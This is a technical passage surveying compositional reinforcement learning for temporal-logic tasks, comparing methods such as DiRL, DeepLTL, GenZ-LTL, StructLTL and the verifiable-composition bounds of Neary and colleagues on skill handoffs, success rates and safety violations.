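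The argument holds with random transitions because each p already includes the environment's randomness. The skills don't have to be optimal either, since a poor skill just has a low p. In practice, DiRL trains skills with shaped rewards for getting closer to the target and staying out of unsafe states, so the policy with the highest shaped reward may not have the highest success probability. The bound still holds because it uses the skill's actual success probability.

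The bound covers avoidance as well as reaching, because a skill completes its edge only if it stays safe on the way. In the coffee example, the robot breaks a decoration before delivery with probability at most 0.12. The actual probability may be much lower, since the 0.12 also includes runs that get stuck without damaging anything.

However, the theorem's bound can be low. Eight skills that each succeed 95% of the time give a product of 0.66. The theorem also uses the true probabilities, which DiRL can only estimate from sample runs. If it measured 97% for each of those eight skills instead of 95%, it would report 0.78. The search makes overestimates more likely because it tends to select paths whose estimates happen to be too high. Žikelić and colleagues avoid sampling error by giving each edge a formal certificate instead.

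### The handoff distribution

The second skill's success probability in the product is its probability of succeeding when it starts from the states where the first skill ends. The distribution of these states is called the handoff distribution.

Suppose the fetching skill succeeds 95% of the time. A delivery skill, trained from random cells in the corridor, succeeds 99% of the time from those cells but only 20% of the time from the corner by the coffee machine. Multiplying the two headline rates gives 94%. The true figure depends on where the fetching skill stops:

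| Share of successful fetches that end in the corner | Probability that both skills succeed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 100% | 19% |

More tests from the corridor would not reveal the problem. Even if the training cells included the corner, it might account for only 1% of starts. The skill could then usually fail from the corner and still average 99% success by succeeding 99.8% of the time elsewhere.

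DiRL deals with this by training and testing the delivery skill from the corner, where the fetching skill stops. If training raises the success rate there to 90%, the product 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, is the correct success rate for the pair. If the corner is a real dead end, the rate stays low and DiRL searches for another path.

The 90% holds only when the delivery skill follows this fetching skill. If the designer instead uses it after a skill that collects the mail and stops in the mail room, the delivery skill may never have started there, so its success rate is unknown. It might even do worse from the corridor than before, because it has since practised only from the corner. Retraining the fetching skill also invalidates the figure if it changes where the robot stops. To use one figure for every order of skills, we would need a success rate that holds from every state in which the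 delivery skill might start.

### Handoffs between learned robot skills

This effect can be large for robot arms. In *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) ran pairs of skills in a simulated kitchen using a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The skills succeeded 98.0% of the time on their own. When one skill started directly from the state in which another had ended, the average success rate over 640 handoffs fell to 14.2%.

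Most of the loss came from the position of the arm. Moving it back to its usual starting pose between skills raised success to 82.8%. Much of the remaining loss came from objects that the first skill had moved. Hiding these objects from the camera made little difference, but putting them back raised success to 92.8%. An open drawer ruined five of the nine skills that could follow it and left three almost unaffected, because the arm hit the drawer on only some routes. A single rate of "success after a handoff" therefore would not describe such a set of skills.

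Errors can also build up along a chain. In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, a 2026 study of robot skills, the worst chains in the benchmark had three skills each. They completed the first skill 88.5% of the time, the first two 34.3% of the time and all three 7.6% of the time. The skills averaged 79% success from their own starting states, so if their successes were independent, all three would succeed about half the time. The average loss across the benchmark was smaller.

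Training skills from more varied starting states helps, but not always enough. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained skills from poses like those near the end of other tasks. When given the correct order and switching times, the robot completed 18% of two-stage tasks, compared with 9% when the experimenters instead reset the robot between stages.

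### Experiments with DiRL

Jothimurugan and colleagues first tested DiRL in a floor plan of nine connected rooms, where an agent chooses its speed and direction. In the main task, the agent starts in the bottom-left room, visits either the top-left or the bottom-right room, and then goes to the top-right room, avoiding an obstacle throughout. The bottom-right room is easier to reach, but walls block the direct path from there to the top-right. DiRL learned to go through the top-left room instead. None of the other methods learned this task, although most did reasonably well on simpler tasks such as reaching one of the two rooms.

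The baselines included the original SPECTRL tool, which trains one policy on a reward for the whole formula, and two methods based on reward machines, one of them hierarchical. Another baseline, R-AVI, combines planning over regions with learned skills like DiRL, but it retrains every skill several times from different starting distributions, while DiRL trains each skill at most once.

DiRL was tested on longer tasks in a building with 16 rooms. In each segment of a task, the agent had to reach a diagonally opposite room through one of two corner rooms, and the longest task had four segments, or eight subtasks in a row. DiRL learned all five tasks, and the training it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. No baseline got beyond a single segment. DiRL also learned all five tasks when some doors were closed.

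The third environment was a simulated robot arm with 25 state variables. The arm had to move its gripper to a block, grasp it, lift it and carry it to a goal. In the hardest version, it also had to choose between two pairs of goals. DiRL learned all three versions, while the baselines were ineffective.

These results are good evidence that splitting a long task into subtasks makes it easier to learn. They are weaker evidence about the search itself, because DiRL could restart from any state it had visited, while the reward-machine baselines trained on the whole task in longer episodes. Some of the gap may come from these restarts. The experiments also provide little evidence about the bound in stochastic environments, since moves in the rooms are deterministic and only the starting position is random.

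### Restarts, fixed paths and loops

Restarting from a visited state is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a real robot. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) train the skills of a simulated arm much as DiRL does. They run each finished skill 500 times, store the complete simulator state at every success, and start the next skill from those states. Without a simulator, a robot could run the earlier skills again before each practice attempt, as Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest. If those skills succeed 30% of the time, the robot needs more than three tries on average to reach a starting state, and it may break something each time it fails.

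DiRL also commits to one path through the graph, regardless of where the robot ends up. Suppose the robot can leave the coffee region through a west or an east door, and it picks up the coffee on the west side half the time and on the east side the other half. The skill for the nearer door succeeds 95% of the time and the skill for the farther door 30%. Always using the same door succeeds 62.5% of the time, while choosing the nearer door each time would succeed 95% of the time.

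Another weakness of DiRL, shared by hierarchical learning for reward machines, is that no skill learns to stop in a place that suits the next one. To address this, *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning*, a 2024 paper that also uses SPECTRL, makes each subtask's policy depend on the subtasks still to come.

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, change the graph instead. Their tool, AutoSpec, looks for edges whose skills fail too often. One of its repairs separates the starting states that led to success from those that led to failure, and builds a smaller region from the successful ones. The preceding skill must then end in this smaller region, so failures in later skills affect how earlier ones are trained. Other repairs remove unreachable parts of a target region, add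 a waypoint or look for a detour. Any run that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original.

On randomly generated layouts of 100 rooms, DiRL alone reached a success probability of about 20%, and AutoSpec raised it to about 60%. Both figures are products of estimated edge probabilities along the best path. AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from, and it could not help another learning algorithm that never completed the later edges.

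Neither method handles repeating tasks, because an abstract graph has no loops. A task such as "patrol rooms A and B forever" has no final vertex to reach. Jothimurugan and colleagues leave even finite repetition, such as "keep fetching cups until the tray is full", to future work.

### Training skills for any order

A library of skills is most useful if the agent can run them in an order nobody planned for. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) train skills directly for this in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*. Their main example is a small racing car that must drive any track built from five kinds of segment, such as straights and sharp right turns, using one skill for each kind.

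They treat training as a game between the car and an adversary. The car drives the current segment, and when it reaches the end, the adversary chooses the next one. The value of ending a segment in a given state is the value of the worst segment that could follow. Suppose the car finishes close to a wall. It then has a 0.95 probability of completing a straight next, but only 0.30 for a sharp right. If it finishes in the middle of the track, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.85. Considering only the next segment, finishing near the wall is worth 0.30 and finishing in the middle is worth 0.85, so the car learns to finish in the middle even if this takes slightly longer.

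They prove that the car's expected reward on the worst track is at least its value in the game. The two can differ because a track is fixed in advance, while the adversary sees where the car is before choosing. For example, suppose a car finishes one turn on the left or right side with equal probability. It always completes the next turn if that turn goes towards the side it is on, but only 40% of the time if it goes towards the other side. The car completes any turn chosen in advance 70% of the time, but an adversary who sees the car's position can always choose the harder turn and reduce this to 40%.

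One environment used sequences of up to 25 track segments, and the other used up to five rooms with three exits each. The order was either random or came from a search for the hardest sequence. The two versions of the new method did better than all four baselines in both environments.

One of these baselines trained each skill from the states in which other skills ended, but rewarded it only for finishing its own subtask. This baseline could not complete long sequences. In the rooms, it sometimes left through the left half of an exit, from which the right exit of the next room was hard to reach. Training from the right starting states is therefore not always enough, and a skill may also need a reward for ending where the next subtask is easier to complete.

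If one subtask cannot be completed from any state in which a skill might end, all those states have the same worst-case value, so worst-case planning does not favor the ones that would help with other subtasks. The designer can prevent this by limiting which subtasks the adversary may choose.

The guarantee also concerns discounted reward, not the probability of satisfying the specification, so it covers an avoidance clause only to the extent that the rewards penalise violating it. For finite environments, a version of Q-learning converges to the best skills for the game, but the car example uses neural networks, for which there is no such proof.

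### Making every skill end in one state

The handoff problem disappears if a skill always ends in the same state. *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea. It splits a formula into what must happen and what must never happen, and trains one skill for each subgoal, such as a delivery address. Each subgoal must be a single state, so the robot always starts its next skill from a known state, whatever order it visits the subgoals in.

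After training, the agent plans over the formula's automaton and the environment's states, using each skill's expected cost and the state in which it ends. For a new formula with the same subgoals, the agent only has to repeat this planning, which took 10 to 50 iterations and no further steps in the environment. The plan accounts for later costs, so the agent can choose a more distant subgoal when that lowers the total cost.

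The theorem requires every skill to be certain to reach its subgoal. It is enough that every step has a finite penalty and the episode ends only at the subgoal. Without discounting, a skill that never arrives then accumulates an infinite penalty, so the best skill always arrives, provided that the expected total penalty for arriving is finite. If every skill is certain to arrive and the plan meets a similar condition, the combined policy completes the task and has the highest possible return. The requirement fails if every route carries some risk of the robot falling into a pit it cannot escape.

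The robot is certain to deliver the coffee, but the avoidance clause has no comparable guarantee, because breaking a rule only adds a penalty. Suppose each step has a penalty of 1 and breaking a decoration has a penalty of 1,000. A 1% risk of breaking one then has an expected penalty of 10, so the robot will accept that risk to save more than 10 steps.

Araki and colleagues tested the method on a delivery grid and two simulated robot arms. It learned much faster than reward machines in all three. But on the arms, each subgoal was a small sphere instead of a single state, and reward machines eventually earned a higher return because they could swing the arm through one sphere towards the next. Only the delivery grid had obstacles, so the arm experiments did not test avoidance.

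## Carrying out new formulas without further training

DiRL has to train new skills for each formula. Skill machines can start on a new formula immediately, but they choose each stage's skill without considering later stages. Other methods that need no further training either search a library of skills for a sequence that fits the new formula's automaton, or use a single trained policy that takes a description of the task and the state of the environment as inputs. Depending on the method, the avoidance clause affects the choice of plan, the choice of each action, or both.

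### Matching stored skills to a new automaton

In early work on automata-guided skill composition, researchers trained a separate sub-policy for each edge of a formula's automaton. Bergeron and colleagues cite a 2019 version of this approach by Xiao Li, Serlin and others, and object that any change to the formula requires retraining.

Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *LTL-Transfer*, made such sub-policies reusable. Their method works as follows:

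1. After training on a set of formulas, the agent runs each learned policy many times from every starting state and records which automaton edge it triggers.
2. It stores each policy and edge as a skill with two conditions, one that must hold while the skill runs and one that holds when it finishes. It also stores the skill's estimated chance of success from each state.
3. Given a new formula, it deletes every automaton edge that no stored skill can trigger safely, meaning without first causing some other transition.
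4. It finds the remaining paths to acceptance and runs the skill most likely to trigger the next edge on one of them. If the skill makes no progress, the agent discards it and tries another.

The avoidance clause applies in the third step. Suppose the agent has learned "eventually get the axe" and "eventually get wood", and the new task is to get wood but not before the axe. The axe skill doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid the wood, so the agent rejects that skill and doesn't start the task. It needs a skill learned from a training formula with a similar restriction.

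In a Minecraft-like grid, the agent trained on 50 formulas and then satisfied over 90% of 500 new ones without violating a safety constraint. Liu and colleagues state that the algorithm is sound, meaning that if it reports success, the run has satisfied the formula. This guarantee is weak, because the automaton tracks the run and would detect a false success. The guarantee doesn't limit how often a skill breaks its condition partway through, which the agent knows only from its sample runs.

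### Planning on a map of regions

Comp-LTL, the method of Bergeron and colleagues, needs no training formulas. It trains one skill per proposition and plans with them on a map. Suppose four regions lie in a row: a western coffee machine, a hall, an eastern coffee machine and the office. The robot starts in the hall and has to fetch coffee and then reach the office. Comp-LTL proceeds in four steps:

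1. It builds a transition system, a graph with one state per region and a move between each pair of neighbours.
2. It labels each move with the skills that might cause it. A move gets a skill's label if it takes the robot closer to a region where that skill could end. The move from the hall to the east gets *coffee* and *office*, and the move to the west gets only *coffee*.
3. It prunes labels that don't determine where the robot will go. The coffee skill could take the robot either way from the hall, and both machines are equally close, so *coffee* disappears from both moves. The method also merges regions with identical labels and moves, and removes *coffee* from the exits of a coffee region, because a robot that is already there has no reason to leave.
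4. It combines the pruned graph with the formula's Büchi automaton and searches for an accepted path.

Here, the plan uses only the office skill, which takes the robot through the eastern coffee region on its way.

The planner applies the avoidance clause during its search. The skills follow the minimum-violation rule and do not depend on the formula, so in the corridor where a decoration blocks the only route to the coffee, the coffee skill alone would take the agent over the decoration. The planner detects the decoration on the path, finds no accepted plan and never starts the skill.

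Bergeron and colleagues sketch proofs that the pruned graph is deterministic, that it contains only moves the skills would make, and that any plan found on it satisfies the formula. The proofs assume that every skill follows the minimum-violation rule exactly, so they don't cover slips or learning errors. The method may also miss a plan that exists, because pruning can remove moves the robot could have made.

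The experiments tested four formulas in the video game with coloured shapes. Comp-LTL took less than 0.06 seconds to prepare for a new formula, while training a reward machine took between 22 minutes and 8.5 hours. Comp-LTL satisfied all four formulas without touching any unnecessary objects. With skills from the original Boolean task algebra, the same planner touched one unnecessary object and failed at least one formula. The reward-machine agent touched three unnecessary objects. These results show that the method can work, but four formulas are too few to estimate a violation rate.

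### Giving the policy a description of the task

Unlike Comp-LTL, which requires a map of which regions border each other, LTL2Action (Vaezipoor et al., 2021) needs no map. Its policy takes the formula itself as input, using a graph neural network to process the formula's syntax tree. Progression updates the formula after each step. The avoidance clause is one branch of the tree, and the network has to learn the meanings of "not" and "until" from rewards.

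Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, let the automaton do this part of the work. For a new formula, their agent:

1. builds a Büchi automaton and finds every path from its current state to a cycle that contains an accepting state;
2. turns each path into a sequence of pairs of sets, where the reach set contains the labels that move the automaton to the next state on the path, and the avoid set contains those that move it to any other state;
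3. estimates the value of each sequence from the robot's current position and picks the best;
4. follows a policy that takes the whole sequence as input, and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

For the coffee task, the sequence starts with "reach *coffee*, avoid *decoration*", then "reach *office*, avoid *decoration*". The avoid sets affect both the choice of sequence and every action.

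The agent trains on random sequences instead of formulas. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for entering an avoid set, and either event ends the episode. The training curriculum starts with short sequences and progresses to longer ones.

This penalty may be too small to rule out a risky route. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a 10-step route that hits a decoration 10% of the time and a 50-step route that is always safe. Jackermeier and Abate use a discount factor of 0.94 in one environment and 0.998 in another. If the collision also happens at step 10, a factor of 0.94 gives the short route a value of 0.43 and the long one 0.05, so the agent takes the risk. With a factor of 0.998, the values are 0.78 and 0.90, so it takes the safe route. If the only alternative is to stand still, which has a value of 0, the agent will accept almost a 50% chance of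 a violation.

Jackermeier and Abate also found that avoiding every other automaton state was too restrictive, so they drop a label from the avoid set if the state change it causes lowers the estimated value by less than 0.4. A label that makes the formula false leaves no sequence to follow, so it stays in the set. But this rule can bring back the endless loop that trapped the skill machine, in which entering the mail room with coffee sends the robot back to fetch more. With a discount factor of 0.998, a 50-step walk back lowers the value by less than 0.1, so the mail room drops out of the avoid set. The robot can then keep taking the short route through the mail room without ever finishing.

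### What DeepLTL achieves on new formulas

Two of the test environments, LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, also appear in later papers. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid in which each of 12 letters appears twice. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot uses distance sensors to drive among eight round zones in four colours. The third environment, FlatWorld, has overlapping regions. The training sequences had at most three stages in LetterWorld and were mostly limited to two in the other two environments.

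On 16 new formulas, DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, and LTL2Action in 7% to 100%. DeepLTL also handled tasks much longer than its training sequences. It completed 98% of tasks that required visiting 12 letters in order and 95% of tasks with six reach-avoid stages. LTL2Action completed 13% of the six-stage tasks.

A formula's size is a poor predictor of its difficulty. DeepLTL succeeded 98% of the time on a formula whose automaton had 656 states, but only 82% of the time on a short one that required avoiding five letters at once. A high average success rate over test formulas therefore doesn't guarantee a high success rate on a new one.

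In one ZoneEnv test, the robot had to account for the avoidance clause when choosing which zone to visit. It had to reach a green or yellow zone without entering blue, and also visit magenta, but the green zone was the dangerous choice. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of runs, LTL2Action in 50.2%, and GCRL-LTL in only 9.2%, because GCRL-LTL considers hazards while acting but not when choosing a zone. These results don't show how many failures were violations.

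Jackermeier and Abate prove a bound on the loss in satisfaction probability, extending Voloshin and colleagues' result on eventual discounting to a distribution of formulas. However, the agents in the experiments used ordinary discounting, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also assumes a policy with the highest possible return, and it bounds only the average loss over formulas. If 100 formulas are equally likely, an average loss of 0.01 could mean complete failure on one of them.

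### One subgoal at a time

*One Subgoal at a Time* presents GenZ-LTL. Like DeepLTL, this method extracts reach and avoid sets from a Büchi automaton, but it gives the policy only the current pair.

One change is to the robot's observations. If the subgoal is "reach blue, avoid green and yellow", the policy sees the distances to the target and to the nearest forbidden zone in each direction, instead of a separate set of distances for each colour. This lets the robot deal with colours it never saw in training. When the number of colours rose from 4 to 10, success on tasks with three reach-avoid stages fell from 96% to 93%, and the violation rate stayed at 2% or 3%. But the robot can't see any zone that the current subgoal doesn't mention, even if entering it would ruin a later stage.

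GenZ-LTL also treats avoidance as a constraint during training. It gives forbidden states a score of 1 and all other states a score of −1, and a second value function estimates the highest score on the rest of the run. Training maximises the reward for reaching the target while keeping this estimate at or below zero. If the estimate is above zero, a state-dependent multiplier gives safety more weight.

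In a deterministic environment, a limit of zero rules out every violation. With random transitions, the limit has the same weakness as the constraint of Manganaris and colleagues, because regression estimates only the average score. If the probability of a violation is p, the average score is 2p − 1, so a limit of zero permits any p up to one half.

The third change is a timeout. If the agent spends much longer on a subgoal than any took in training, it marks that subgoal as unsatisfiable and tries another. In one test, the agent had to reach either a place that was both blue and green or a magenta zone, but no zones overlapped. With GenZ-LTL, the agent gave up on the first option and went to magenta, while with the other methods it often got stuck. A timeout would also help with the skill machine's futile search for a cell that is both a coffee machine and the office.

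### Success and violation rates

*One Subgoal at a Time* reports violations separately from other failures. Each row of the table gives success and violation rates averaged over four formulas, with 500 runs per formula. The remaining runs neither satisfied nor violated the formula before time ran out.

| Test formulas | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, from the DeepLTL tests | 62% / 7% | 87% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
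| LetterWorld, more complex | 24% / 20% | 76% / 1% | 95% / 0% |
| ZoneEnv, from the DeepLTL tests | 57% / 17% | 91% / 4% | 99% / 1% |
| ZoneEnv, more complex | 12% / 17% | 87% / 3% | 98% / 1% |

Most of DeepLTL's failures were runs that didn't finish, which are often less harmful than violations. Methods can also rank differently by success rate than by violation rate. On one of the more complex ZoneEnv formulas, DeepLTL succeeded in 78% of runs and violated the formula in 12%. RAD-embeddings, a method whose policy reads a learned summary of the whole automaton, succeeded in 62% and violated the formula in 2%. The RAD-embeddings result may well be better for a robot among people.

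DeepLTL scored lower in LetterWorld here than in its own paper, for example 81% instead of 97% on a formula with three reach-avoid stages. One likely reason is that the original test sampled actions from the policy, while this one took a fixed action in each state. Sampling raised DeepLTL's success rate but also its violation rate, so some of the gap between the two methods depends on how actions were chosen.

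Violation rates were higher on longer runs. One ZoneEnv task was to keep visiting the blue and green zones while always avoiding the yellow and magenta ones, in episodes ten times as long as those in training. GenZ-LTL entered a forbidden zone in 7% of runs and DeepLTL in 39%. If the risk per step stayed constant, GenZ-LTL would do so in about half of runs ten times as long as these.

GenZ-LTL kept its advantage with a simulated four-legged robot that is harder to control. On the four ZoneEnv formulas from the DeepLTL tests, it succeeded in 95% of runs and violated the formula in 4%, while DeepLTL succeeded in 9% and violated the formula in 23%. These rates are measurements, and no theorem bounds GenZ-LTL's probability of violating a new formula.

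### Describing each stage with a short formula

Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, return to policies that take the whole sequence as input. Their method, StructLTL, replaces DeepLTL's sets of labels with short Boolean formulas. Suppose there are four propositions, a to d, and the automaton moves forward on the labels {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. DeepLTL gives the network all four labels, while StructLTL gives it the equivalent formula a ∧ ¬c.

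The network encodes each proposition, joins these encodings with "and" to form clauses, and then joins the clauses with "or". An attention mechanism, which computes a weight for each part of its input, then adjusts the encoding of the current stage to account for later ones. StructLTL's avoid formulas cover only labels that make the task impossible or undo progress along the chosen path.

StructLTL also assumes that the designer knows which combinations of propositions can occur. It can therefore rule out blue-and-green before the robot sets out, whereas GenZ-LTL detects the problem only after a timeout.

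The short formulas helped most in a simulated warehouse, where a robot carries crates and vases between regions and several propositions are often true at once. In one test, agents trained on conditions with at most two propositions joined by "and" were tested on conditions with three, such as holding a crate and a vase in region A. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs on the six test formulas, and DeepLTL in 4% to 78%. A version of GenZ-LTL without the reduced observations, which don't suit the warehouse, succeeded in 45% to 77%.

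The main evaluation used 18 finite tasks, on which StructLTL succeeded in 80% to 99% of runs. Jackermeier and colleagues also plot violation rates during training, and StructLTL's are generally lower than the other methods'. StructLTL trains with the same rewards of 1 and −1 as DeepLTL, so it can make the same trade-off between speed and risk. All the evidence for its safety is experimental.

### Does looking ahead help?

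*One Subgoal at a Time* argues that showing the policy later subgoals does more harm than good, because a new formula may require a longer sequence of subgoals than any in training. The number of possible sequences also grows exponentially with their length, and the robot may be unable to see the later targets. When the experimenters hid half of the environment, the paper's method, GenZ-LTL, had a higher success rate and a lower violation rate than DeepLTL.

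These comparisons don't isolate the effect of looking ahead, because GenZ-LTL also has simpler observations and safety-constrained training. The 2026 experiments come closer. Jackermeier and colleagues changed ZoneEnv so that all green zones disappear for the rest of the episode once the robot enters a purple one. They tested eight finite tasks and identified three as requiring the robot to plan ahead. Averaging their success rates within each group gives:

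| Tasks | GenZ-LTL | GenZ-LTL, full observations | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five other tasks | 96% | 91% | 92% | 96% |
| three tasks that need planning ahead | 55% | 54% | 85% | 93% |

On the five other tasks, GenZ-LTL without its simplified observations did no better than DeepLTL. This suggests that much of its earlier advantage in success rate came from those observations rather than from ignoring later subgoals. With the simplified observations, it matched StructLTL's success rate on these tasks and needed fewer steps.

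On the three tasks that need planning ahead, both versions of GenZ-LTL failed almost half the time. The simplest example is "visit purple and visit green". The formula allows either order, but the agent has to visit green first to succeed. GenZ-LTL cannot represent this and succeeded in 51% of runs, about what one would expect if it went to whichever colour was closer. DeepLTL succeeded in 90% and StructLTL in 95%.

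Jackermeier and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, removing everything but the current stage from StructLTL's input. This version learned quickly at first but levelled off at a lower success rate.

The objection about longer sequences has some support, since DeepLTL's success rate fell faster than GenZ-LTL's as the number of subgoals grew. But StructLTL was trained on sequences of at most two stages and achieved high success rates on chains of up to 12. The objection about hidden targets remains unanswered, because the 2026 experiments didn't restrict what the robot could see.

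### When the nearest button is a dead end

Suppose a robot has to press a button and then reach a cylinder. The near button is 20 steps away, inside a pen whose gate locks behind the robot. If the gate stayed open, the cylinder would be another 30 steps away. The far button is 50 steps away in the open, and the cylinder is 30 steps beyond it. With a discount of 0.99, the values are:

| What the agent estimates | near button | far button |
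|---|---|---|
| reaching the button only | **0.82** | 0.61 |
| button, then cylinder, after training with locking gates | 0 | **0.45** |
| button, then cylinder, after training with open gates | **0.61** | 0.45 |

A GenZ-LTL agent uses the first row and enters the pen. Its timeout can't help because the automaton has already advanced and the cylinder is the only subgoal left. The agent eventually marks the cylinder as unsatisfiable and gives up. *One Subgoal at a Time* suggests trying other orders if the agent can restart in the same environment. LTL-Transfer has a similar weakness because it picks the skill most likely to complete the next edge.

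DeepLTL and StructLTL can use the second row if they encountered locking gates in training and can tell from their observations which pen has one. Otherwise, they use the third row and also walk into the pen. In the 2026 experiments, the agents trained in the environment with disappearing green zones, so they had a chance to learn about that dead end. Comp-LTL would avoid the pen only if its map showed that the gate works in only one direction.

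Even an agent with perfect estimates may accept some risk of getting trapped. Suppose the gate locks only with probability p. Pressing the near button first is then worth 0.61(1 − p), which is more than the far button's 0.45 when p is below about 0.26. If p is 0.2, the agent still chooses the near button and fails 20% of the time, although the far button would always have worked.

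## From the success rates of skills to a bound for the whole task

The policies that take new formulas have measured success rates, but they have no bound for an untested formula. DiRL has a bound, but only for skills tested in the order in which they will run. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound for skills run in any order, so a designer can calculate it before the robot acts in a new environment. This bound requires each skill to meet a stronger condition.

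### Entry and exit conditions

In this framework, a skill consists of a policy, a time limit and two sets of states. The entry conditions are the states in which the skill may start, and the exit conditions are those in which it has finished. The skill succeeds if it reaches an exit state within the time limit. Its specification is a number p, the minimum probability with which it must succeed from *every* entry state.

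A set of skills is composable if the exit conditions of each skill lie either entirely inside or entirely outside the entry conditions of every other skill. Suppose the fetching skill may finish anywhere within 1 metre of the coffee machine, but the delivery skill may start only within half a metre of it. They are not composable, because the robot can start delivering from some of the places where it may finish fetching but not from others. The designer could require the fetching skill to finish closer to the machine, or train the delivery skill to start anywhere within 1 metre of it.

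These definitions cover only reaching, so violating the avoidance clause has to count as a failure. In the main example, an agent crosses a labyrinth where some rooms contain lava. Touching the lava ends the run, so any run that reaches the exit has avoided it. The number p is valid only for hazards that counted as failures during testing. If a new formula also forbids wet floors, the designer has to measure p again.

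For a task with several stages, the state must also include the state of the task's automaton, as in the product MDP.

### The high-level model and its theorem

The high-level model is a small MDP whose actions are the skills. Each of its ordinary states is a group of environment states from which the same skills can start. The model also has a goal state and a failure state. Skill c succeeds with probability p_c, which moves the model to the state where c ends. Otherwise, the model moves to the failure state. A policy for this model is a planner that chooses the next skill after each handoff.

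Neary and colleagues prove that if every skill succeeds with probability at least p_c from every one of its entry states, then for any planner

P(the real system reaches its target) ≥ P(the high-level model reaches its goal).

The proof covers one path through the model at a time. The path "fetch, then deliver" has probability p₁p₂ in the model. In the real environment, the fetching skill succeeds with probability at least p₁. We don't know which exit state it will stop in, but each is an entry state for delivery, and delivery succeeds from each with probability at least p₂. Once fetching has succeeded, the chance that delivery succeeds is an average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely each exit state is, so it is at least p₂ whatever the weights are. The robot therefore completes both skills with probability at least p₁p₂.

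Induction extends this to longer paths. If the planner chooses at random, its choices contribute the same factors on both sides. Summing over all the paths that reach the goal gives the theorem, since a single run can't follow two paths.

The unknown weights in the average are the handoff distribution. DiRL has to sample from this distribution, but the bound here does not depend on it because p is a worst-case value.

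### Dividing a target among the skills

A designer usually starts from a target for the whole task, such as a 0.95 probability of success, and needs to know how reliable each skill must be. Neary and colleagues pose this as an optimisation problem that minimises the sum of the p_c, provided some planner reaches the goal with probability at least 0.95. The other variables are the expected numbers of times the planner runs each skill in each state, which determine the planner. The constraints multiply these numbers by the p_c, which makes the problem bilinear, but a standard solver can find its global optimum.

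For k skills in a row, the total is smallest when every skill has the same success rate, the k-th root of 0.95. This rate is 0.975 for two skills, 0.983 for three and 0.990 for five.

The algorithm repeatedly trains the skill that is furthest below its required success rate, tests it, and solves the problem again with new constraints. A skill's requirement can't be lower than the rate the skill has already achieved and, once its training budget is used up, can't be higher than that rate either.

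Suppose the first of three skills has reached a success rate of 0.999 and the third has stopped improving at 0.97. To meet the target of 0.95, the second then needs 0.95 / (0.999 × 0.97), or about 0.980. If the third had stopped at 0.94, even a perfect second skill would not be enough, and the planner would have to find a path that avoids the third. If none exists, the algorithm reports that the problem is infeasible, and the designer has to lower the target, allow more training or define other subtasks.

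### The labyrinth experiments

In the first experiment, the labyrinth was a grid with 1,600 states, and each action had a 10% chance of having the effect of a different action. The agent had twelve skills for crossing the rooms, and the target probability of success was 0.95.

The algorithm began with the shortest route, which needed four skills but went through the lava rooms. One skill had to succeed 97% of the time but had reached only 88% after 500,000 training steps. The algorithm then switched to a route around the lava with five skills, each of which had to succeed 99% of the time, and trained those until the calculated success rate passed the target. It never trained three of the twelve skills, because neither route used them.

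Throughout training, the model's predictions closely matched the measured success rate of the whole system. The method needed fewer than 2 million steps, compared with about 30 million for a single policy trained on the whole task. Neary and colleagues say this comparison isn't fair, because only their method was given the entry and exit conditions in advance.

The results were similar when the agent saw only images of its surroundings. The lava skill's success rate rose to 94%, but the predicted rate for the whole route that used it was 91%, so the algorithm again chose the longer route. In a third version, the agent rolled a ball through a simulated labyrinth with continuous positions and speeds. The agent met the target after 450,000 steps, while a single policy had not met it after 13 million.

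The ball task also tested transfer, in four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. The first needed three skills and 150,000 training steps. In the second, the algorithm reused two of these skills and trained one more. By the fourth, it already had every skill it needed, so it could calculate, without taking a step there, that the combination would meet the target.

### A robot on loose gravel

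*A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) used the same framework to drive a wheeled robot around a building. Each skill could start within 3 metres of a given point but had to finish within 1 metre of the next point, with similar limits on the robot's heading. A successful skill therefore left the robot well inside the region where the next skill could start.

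They tested each skill 100 times in simulation. One of the six skills on the planned route succeeded 90% of the time but needed 95%, and more training raised its success rate to 100%. The product of the six measured rates was then 0.951, just above the target of 0.95. Four runs on the real robot looked almost the same as those in a more detailed simulator.

The researchers then blocked the route with a barricade. The planner switched to a route on the other side of the building, which reused two skills and required four new ones. This combination succeeded five times in a row in the detailed simulator but failed on the real robot, because the robot never reached the final heading for one skill. The likely cause was loose gravel, which the simulator didn't reproduce accurately.

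This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a success rate measured in a simulator applies only to the simulator. Dividing the task into skills made the repair easier. The researchers changed the headings for the failing skill and retrained it along with its two neighbours. The robot then completed the route consistently.

### An average is not a worst case

The theorem requires p to hold from every entry state. In the labyrinths, Neary and colleagues estimated p as an average over 300 runs that started in randomly chosen entry states. They call the results "only rough estimates" of the worst case but argue that these were good enough for planning.

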